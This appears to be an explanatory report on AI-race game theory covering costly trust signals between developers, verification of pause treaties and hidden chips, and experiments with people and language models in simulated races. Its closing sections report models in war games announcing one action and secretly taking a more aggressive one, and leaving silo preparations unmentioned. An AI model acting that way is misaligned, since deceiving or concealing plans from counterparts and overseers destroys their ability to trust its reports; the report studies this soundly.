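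In Yoder and Haynes's payoff tables, a state gets 0 if both sides compete and −1 if it cooperates while the other cheats. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating. For an untrustworthy state, those two payoffs are reversed. If each side thinks the other is 20 percent likely to be trustworthy, cooperating in the first round shows that a state is trustworthy only if that round matters between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second. If they think the likelihood is only 10 percent, the range is 20 to 25 percent.

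Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union announced large cuts to its conventional forces in Europe. A government that still planned to expand westward would have needed those forces, so the cuts would have hurt it more than they would have hurt a government that wanted only security.

Scholars disagree about how far such steps persuaded the Americans. The chapter *The End of the Cold War* examines whether the two sides came to trust each other or remained uncertain. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation covering nine cases of Soviet reassurance, argues that American policymakers believed a signal when the leaders who sent it had risked their own political positions. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as predicted. But players cooperated much less often than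 the model predicts, especially when they began with little trust.

Kydd's theory implies that trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other, but this depends on the payoffs. In Yoder and Haynes's tables, the other side's trust is worth 2 to either kind of state, whereas in the AI example it is worth more to the opportunist. With the AI payoffs in the same two-round model, no first step works if each side thinks the other is less than about 30 percent likely to be careful. Above that level, the first step has to matter at least a third more than everything that follows. This condition is hard to meet in a race whose stakes rise as AI improves, because an opportunist can behave well until the prize is large enough.

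### What would each signal cost a developer that means to race?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued early on, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, that AI companies need ways to earn each other's trust. They list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is greater confidence that others will cooperate, and the other four are changes to the payoffs, namely a higher M, a higher W, a lower B and a lower R. They argue that companies should be willing to make sacrifices to show credibly that they intend to cooperate. They suggest explaining release decisions, admitting visitors to the lab and opening systems to outside scrutiny, among other things, but they don't work out which of these would require a large sacrifice from a company that meant to race.

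CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts possible AI signals into Quek's four kinds. It counts public promises to test models as tied hands, test facilities as sunk costs, tracking the use of chips in data centres as an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. These labels describe when a developer bears the cost, but a rival also needs to know whether a signal would cost an opportunist more than it would cost a careful developer.

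| Signal | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a developer that means to race |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | staff time, risk of leaks | the secrecy that a breakout needs |
| Published risk reports | staff time | the same, unless someone checks them |
| Delayed release | lost sales | lost sales, but its research continues |
| Spending on safety | the money | the same, unless it gives up the means to race |
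| Legal liability | little, if accidents are rare | more, up to what it can pay |

**Outside evaluators** are the most promising of these. As calculated earlier, a breakout stops being worthwhile for the opportunist if its rival is more than 32 percent likely to find out in time to respond. Evaluators who could warn the rival in time would remove the opportunist's whole advantage. They need enough access to notice a breakout, and the company must not be able to remove them quietly. An open dismissal would itself warn the rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research from several industries showing that audits make an organisation's claims more credible than self-reporting does. But people may also believe an auditor who has seen too little, which would help an opportunist.

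**Published risk reports** are easier to imitate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks, so having one does little to distinguish a company from its competitors. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) predicts that companies will favour visible signals over real precautions when the signals take fewer resources and enforcement relies on what outsiders can verify. A policy also does little to constrain a company whose managers can set it aside. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and to make its risk thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders. Those changes would make a broken promise easier to prove and more damaging to the company.

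**Delayed releases** cost sales, but a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld from the public Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave selected partners access so they could fix their software, and published a 244-page report on the model, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. A critic in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* called the company's warnings hype. Anthropic pointed out that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of the most serious vulnerabilities. These findings are good evidence that the danger was real, but they don't show whether Anthropic would slow its research if a rival did.

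A delay may not be the developer's own choice. OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, so a rival may have reason to worry when a company holds back its best models.

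**Spending on safety** is usually a sunk cost, and an opportunist that expects to win the race can afford it. The spending would be more informative if the developer gave up something that only an aggressor needs, as the Soviet Union did when it cut its troops. For example, a company might commit part of its computing power to safety research. The contract would have to be one it could not cancel, because a safety budget that managers can redirect next month does not make a breakout less valuable. If the contract lowered the value of a breakout from 3.2 to below 2.5, the opportunist would hold back.

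**Legal liability** constrains a developer only weakly. Suppose breaking out raises the chance of a serious accident from 10 to 20 percent. Damages would then deter the opportunist only if they cost it more than 7, over twice what it gets from a breakout. A fine for breaking a pledge can be ten times smaller and still deter it, because the fine doesn't depend on an accident happening. Askell and colleagues note that a company can't lose more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to the worst disasters. An overconfident developer also expects few accidents, so it has little fear of being sued.

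### When openness makes a rival speed up

A developer that shows it is careful can also reveal that it is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves. A rival has reason to be more cautious once it learns that the danger is real, but it may also hurry because it infers that the lab is probably well advanced.

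In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of labs that find such a danger are advanced, and a rival will speed up if it thinks the lab is more than 60 percent likely to be advanced. Advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up, so only 18 percent of them issue a warning, compared with 28 percent of other labs. As a result, the share of advanced labs among those that warn falls to exactly 60 percent. The rival is then indifferent between speeding up and not, and speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. A rival should therefore not treat silence as a sign of carelessness, since advanced labs have the most to reveal and are the most likely to stay silent.

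Ding proves that warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if the lab's only reward is greater safety. An accident would hurt the lab too, so it warns only when the protection outweighs the extra racing. But in the example, a large enough outside reward, such as a subsidy or publicity, makes the rival speed up after every warning, and the warnings then increase the risk.

Ding says public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement about Mythos changed OpenAI's plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the announcement "fear-based marketing", so he at least thought it promoted the model. News of progress has prompted OpenAI to act on another occasion. The company reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

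A confidential channel for warning defenders would help. When Ding adds one to the example, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. But a warning the rival never sees cannot reassure it. To earn trust without revealing a lead, a developer would need an intermediary to tell the rival only whether the developer was keeping its pledge.

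Openness can also give away know-how. Askell and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to withhold private data, code tied to their own infrastructure, and systems that others could easily misuse. They suggest that companies increase openness gradually, each waiting for the other to respond before revealing more. This limits what a careful developer can lose at each step, but an opportunist also risks little by taking the early steps.

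## How much verification does an agreement to pause need?

A developer's own signals can only make its restraint more believable, but a treaty could let each side check the other. Verification means establishing by inspection or measurement that a rival is keeping its word. In Gan's game, two countries decide how much verification to use.

One country leads the other by six months. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race and each gets 1.0. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. A country that discovers the other's secret advance in time can restart its own programme, and the two are then in an ordinary race. The time it has to do this is called the response window.

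### How often must inspectors catch a breakout?

Let *m* be the average number of findings per month against a country that is secretly advancing, and *w* the response window in months. These are unrelated to the payoffs M and W. If findings arrive at random, the chance that none arrives within the window is e^(−*mw*), so inspectors catch the advance in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*).

Suppose the rival is complying. A country that also complies gets M. A country that breaks out gets B if nobody notices in time and R if somebody does. It has paid for the monitoring either way, so that cost doesn't affect the choice.

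1. Complying is at least as good as breaking out when M ≥ e^(−*mw*)B + (1 − e^(−*mw*))R.
2. The chance of escaping detection, e^(−*mw*), must therefore be at most (M − R)/(B − R). With the original payoffs this is 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent.
3. Taking logarithms, *m* must be at least ln((B − R)/(M − R))/*w*. That comes to 0.383/*w*, or 0.032 findings a month if the window is 12 months.

At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it within the window. That chance is still enough to deter a breakout, and it matches the threshold in the repeated game.

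A government might still break out of the pause because it valued victory more than its rival supposed, or because it underestimated the inspectors. It would then succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

### How much will each side pay?

Gan sets the cost of each unit of monitoring, η, at 27 for each country. A country accepts the agreement only if M − η*m* is at least R, so *m* can be at most (M − R)/η findings a month. With Gan's numbers, that is 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

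At the start of the pause, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month. This costs each country 0.86, well below the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint. Cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent would cost 5.2, more than either country would spend. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout would succeed 51 percent of the time.

Deterrence requires at least 0.383/*w* findings a month, and neither country will pay for more than 0.056, so the window *w* must be at least 6.9 months to support an agreement.

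### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep acquiring chips. Computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of competing labs, and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks the agreement later has the same AI but more capacity to improve it, so it takes less time to catch up with the leader, which is still pausing.

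| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile when the last column falls below 1.0, the payoff from a race. This happens at month 18.9, even though the leader's capability lead is the same as on the first day. A fixed deadline for detecting violations would fail for the same reason. Detecting a breakout after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

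Changing one assumption at a time gives other dates:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because, without it, Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If the agreement makes the follower keep up, the risk under mutual restraint falls from 10 to 6.8 percent and M rises to 2.6. A breakout is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more to prevent one. At 31.8 months, the figure for half the monitoring cost, the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies.

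Gan compares these results with Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. None of the dates in the table comes close to the five years that pause would last.

### What the dates depend on

The dates are not forecasts, because both the cost of monitoring and the payoffs are illustrative. If a breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, deterrence would cost each country 4.0 even on the first day, and there would be no agreement.

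Gan also makes the strong assumption that a breakout is decisive as soon as the follower passes the frozen leader. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6. Most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and it has nobody to copy once it is in front. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to disable its rival.

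Gan assumes the leader's window stays fixed at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the last date falls at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

Evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could never begin at Gan's monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost. If the countries were also equal in capability, either would be ahead as soon as it broke out, and no amount of monitoring would deter it unless a breakout needed a substantial lead to be decisive.

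Detection deters only if the country that discovers a breakout would restart. With the original payoffs it would, since a race is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But in Gan's simulation, a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait, as in the game of chicken. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. An agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

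### Pausing alone

A country can also pause without any agreement. In Gan's simulation, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes.

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
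| Both pause for 36 months | 2% |

A year's pause by the leader alone is nearly as safe as a year's pause by both. An agreement mainly helps by letting the pause last longer without the follower overtaking the leader.

These figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced level of AI also ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by stopping it. If the other programme continues and stays dangerous, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 94 percent chance. The benefit of either pause therefore depends heavily on whether the other programme remains dangerous afterwards.

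### When inspection gives away too much

The only drawback of monitoring in Gan's game is its cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the cost of inspections usually negligible compared with that of arming or war. They think the main obstacle to arms control is that an inspector who learns enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn how to defeat it.

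In one model, monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. If inspections also expose weaknesses, there may be no level of access that meets both requirements.

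Exposure could also increase the monitoring needed. Suppose each country learned enough about the other from inspections to raise the value of a breakout from 3.2 to 4.0 in Gan's game. Inspectors would have to catch 50 percent of breakouts instead of 32 percent.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

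Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because spies could easily count ships that took years to build. They could not agree to limit aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could switch to making military ones, so limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

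Better inspection methods can ease the conflict between verifying an agreement and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The two countries banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after American negotiators devised narrower checks. These included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the other missiles made there.

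These cases show that the conflict can prevent an agreement, but not how often it does. Domestic politics matters too. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, argues that uncertainty caused by social unrest or a change of leader can make arms control possible.

Large AI data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide. But their chips, like aircraft, have more than one use. The same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, and satellite images cannot show which. Inspectors who go inside get close to the models, code and customer data that a rival would most like to steal.

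### What can inspectors check now?

The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have inspectors continuously check how countries use the chips at declared sites, partly by measuring power, heat and network traffic.

Counting chips is the easiest part of verifying a pause. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with access to a data centre could immediately start counting its chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed.

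Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. One approach is for the developer to save copies of the model regularly during training and log the data used. Inspectors then repeat selected parts of the run to see whether they get the same result. They also add up the computing time that all the declared work needed and compare it with what the site could supply. If little is left over, the site lacked the capacity for a secret training run.

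*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The table shows five of them. It also includes interviews and whistleblower programmes, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assesses.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | ready | labour-intensive, and not continuous |
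| Power measurements | ready for rough checks | other heavy computing looks similar |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer signals | needs engineering | a stolen digital key could fake a location |
| Checking records of training runs | needs research | needs computers that both sides trust |
| Counting operations on the chip | needs research | no working prototype |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | nearly ready | depends on what staff know and will reveal |

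Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Counters built into chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

To verify a pause, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the flow of data between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is more doubtful, because developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

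Imperfect methods may still be enough for deterrence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three based on chips or devices attached to them and three on people. If each layer had a 7 percent chance of catching a breakout within the window, the six together would have a 35 percent chance, just above what Gan's game requires. To cut a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent, each layer would need a 32 percent chance of catching it. These figures assume that the layers are fully independent. Real layers would overlap more, since a government that hid a site from satellites would probably choose its staff carefully too.

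If no verification method is good enough, a country could switch off its chips and let its rival's inspectors confirm it. This is simple to check, but the country could no longer use the chips to serve customers. In Gan's game, if that loss lowered the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.0, inspectors would have to catch 55 percent of breakouts, and monitoring would have to be about 44 percent cheaper for an agreement to be possible.

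### Checking without exposing secrets

Several proposals aim to do for data centres what the sensor did at the missile factory. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without making states or companies reveal their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that combines simple monitoring devices in each data centre with a separate centre that both sides have inspected. The separate centre would analyse the evidence without revealing the confidential data behind it.

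The system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would work with existing chips, and confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure nobody had tampered with the wiring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which avoids the need to trust each chip. These records would provide evidence only about declared data centres.

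False alarms are another problem. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but a faulty sensor's reading might look like a violation. If there were a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each month, and any false alarm restarted the race, a 36-month pause would have about a 30 percent chance of collapsing even if both countries complied. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations to distinguish technical errors from cheating. However, each month spent investigating leaves less time to respond.

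### Hidden chips and hidden research

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think verification is most likely to fail at finding undeclared data centres. New chips are fairly easy to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but a separate search for large data centres located only about 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

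Satellites can reliably identify data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by their cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state were hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), that many chips may be enough to train a leading model.

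Tracking new chips could slow the shrinking of the window in Gan's model. The window shrinks there because a secret programme can use all of a country's growing computing power. If every new chip went to a monitored site, a hidden programme would have only the chips it had at the start, and a country that seized monitored chips would reveal its breakout at once.

Better algorithms would work in the opposite direction. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 at the slowest rate and fewer than 30 at the fastest. A long pause would therefore have to limit research as well as chip use.

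Limits on research are even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready for use. Barnett notes that few people can advance the most capable AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. States may also refuse to admit inspectors to classified research programmes or military data centres, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe.

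Gan's pause begins when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering, so a secret project might need few human researchers. It might also need few chips, since a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. A country could not easily prove that it had deleted such a model, because the files would fit on an ordinary hard drive and anyone could have copied them. Barnett therefore recommends stopping before anyone trains models that can do this work, while inspectors still only need to look for large training runs.

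## How do people and language models behave in simulated races?

The theory so far assumes that players work out which choice is best for them. Researchers have begun to study how people and AI models actually choose in games that last from a few minutes to several hours.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online to act as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6.

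The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

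The four payoffs used earlier are the average earnings when each player keeps the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | M | B | R | W | Trust needed to hold back | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | racing is always better | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3% | 56% |

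At 10 percent, racing is the dominant strategy, and both players prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. The 60 and 90 percent versions are stag hunts. At 60 percent, a player should hold back only if it is more than 68 percent sure that its rival will, while at 90 percent it needs to be only 3 percent sure.

People's choices barely followed these differences. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. When racing was dominant, they still chose Safe more than a third of the time. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference, although Domingos and Han had predicted that it would make people more careful. Before the race, people picked one of six coin-flip bets to test their attitudes to risk. Their picks did not predict their choices in the race, although Domingos and Han had expected attitudes to risk to affect how often people chose Unsafe.

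The researchers preregistered these predictions, publishing them before they collected data. They added the 10 percent version later. People were somewhat more reckless in it than in the other two, but the difference is small and can't be distinguished from noise in round-by-round regressions.

Some recklessness makes sense even at 90 percent, because players can change their choice during the race. In a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units instead of 59. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe after that finishes half a step behind and loses the prize, but keeps about 17 units. A tie would be worth only 7 on average because of the risk.

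Domingos and Han built a model in which players imitate strategies that earn more, including ones that copy the rival's last move. If earnings strongly guide imitation, nearly every choice is Unsafe at 10 and 60 percent, and almost none is at 90 percent. To match the much flatter pattern in their data, they had to assume that earnings only weakly influence people and that people sometimes switch strategy at random.

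### Reciprocity and falling behind

The remaining findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high. Given how often people chose Unsafe overall, that corresponds to roughly a 46 percent chance after a Safe move and 67 percent after an Unsafe one.

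A rival like this would hold back 54 percent of the time after seeing restraint and 33 percent of the time after seeing racing. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, racing is still narrowly the better choice for a developer facing this rival. Restraint would be better if the first figure were above 59 percent.

The effect may be smaller than this, because two people who are both inclined to be reckless will also appear to copy each other. In the exploratory regression, a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubles the odds that a player who just chose Safe will choose Unsafe next. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, it raises those odds by only a third, and the increase narrowly misses statistical significance.

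The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were one step ahead had about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This estimate is just significant (p = 0.048) when the regression includes each player's first choice of the race, and not significant without it (p = 0.113). But players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. People who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to do so later.

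The experiment had no version without a rival. It therefore cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

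The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe over whole races, with ten races at each level of risk. The figures for people again start with the second round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
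| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most sensitive to risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. It chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, which implies that it nearly always chose Safe at 60 percent too. At every level of risk, both players do better if they both stick to the choice Opus 5 favored than if they both stick to the other one. Two copies of the same model can reach this outcome more easily than two strangers because they reason alike, and the study doesn't show what Opus 5 would do against a different model.

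Players run by the same model behaved much more alike than people did. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of play by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player and 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5 players fell into two, both of which begin with mutual restraint.

A language model can come close to people's average without playing like them. GPT-5.4 nano's average was only 2 points below people's, but about half of its games fitted none of the eleven patterns. In a statistical model that predicts the next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano.

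Instructions could change a model's behaviour almost completely. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A rival that knew which model a company used to make its decisions, but not the model's instructions, would therefore know little about how the company would act.

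Pham and colleagues did not test how well the seven models understood the game. They tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. Stronger models may do better.

Adding rivals steadily increases racing in Gan's model, but it did not in a version of the simulated race with three to five companies. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. This is a weak test of the theory because it included only these two small models, and adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round.

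With no description of the executive, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because Unsafe moves put a player in the lead, so the leaders include more of the reckless players. The same problem makes it hard to tell from the human data how falling behind affects people's choices.

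### Teams that can negotiate

Players in these races could not talk to each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a much freer exercise, Intelligence Rising. Teams play the United States, China and two or more technology companies over several simulated years. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two other actions, such as a treaty, a cyberattack or a takeover of a company. Teams can keep their choices secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

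The researchers drew on 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included people who worked on AI or AI policy or were training to do so.

In only a few games did teams agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Some games ended in conflict when the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, much as the theory of preventive sabotage predicts.

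Teams playing companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of delaying because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

Many of the players worried about AI risk in real life, but the game gave them reasons to race. A team in the last turn has little to gain from waiting, because it has no later turn in which to use the time. The rules also gave teams goals to win. People playing a company may do what they think a company would do, in which case their behaviour is evidence of their expectations rather than of how companies behave.

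Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best results came from early recognition of the danger, years of building trust, and treaties with strong verification. However, the game is poor evidence that verification works, because its rules already made cheating harder when teams put more effort into inspections. The findings also rest on the memories of three facilitators who had helped design the game and judged the players' moves. They wrote reports for only 17 of the 43 games.

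### Do language models do what they announce?

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model publicly announced an action and privately chose the one it would take. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A model learned of its rival's announcement only after both had acted, so an announcement could build a reputation but not influence the rival that turn.

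Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini 50 percent. Claude's reliability depended heavily on the stakes:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched the announcement | Less aggressive | More aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The opportunist in the theory of reassurance behaves much the same way. Claude's rivals could see its record but did not adapt to it. A developer's honesty about small matters may likewise be weak evidence of what it will do when a breakout is within reach.

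A reputation for restraint did not protect a player either. In games without a deadline, rivals believed GPT-5.2 would hold back, escalated against it and won all four of its games against other models. When two copies of GPT-5.2 met, they went 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. Two copies of Claude, which also found each other credible, escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. These are single games, but they illustrate that convincing a rival you will hold back helps only if the rival wants to hold back too.

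GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a known deadline. Its highest level of escalation in a typical game rose from nuclear posturing to threats of all-out nuclear attack, and it won six of eight games. This fits the result that restraint unravels when players know which round is the last. But the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

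Threats rarely made a rival back down. After a move at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, and no model made a concession, even when it was losing. The rules discouraged backing down, because in each turn the more aggressive side gained territory at the other's expense. Unlike in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, two players could not both gain by holding back, so Payne's games are better evidence about honesty than about willingness to cooperate.

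No people played in Payne's games, but Payne cites an earlier exercise by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts. The exercise was based on a crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

Language models also kept some preparations quiet in another war game, *Age of LLM* (2026), in which each side had limited information about the other. They announced 48 percent of missile launches but were much less likely to mention building the silos. Nobody had told them to hide anything, and they may have been concealing their plans or just leaving out a routine step. About 28 percent of the messages that losing models sent at the end of a game contained threats or boasts. Silence about preparations is the greater problem for a rival because it leaves less time to respond.

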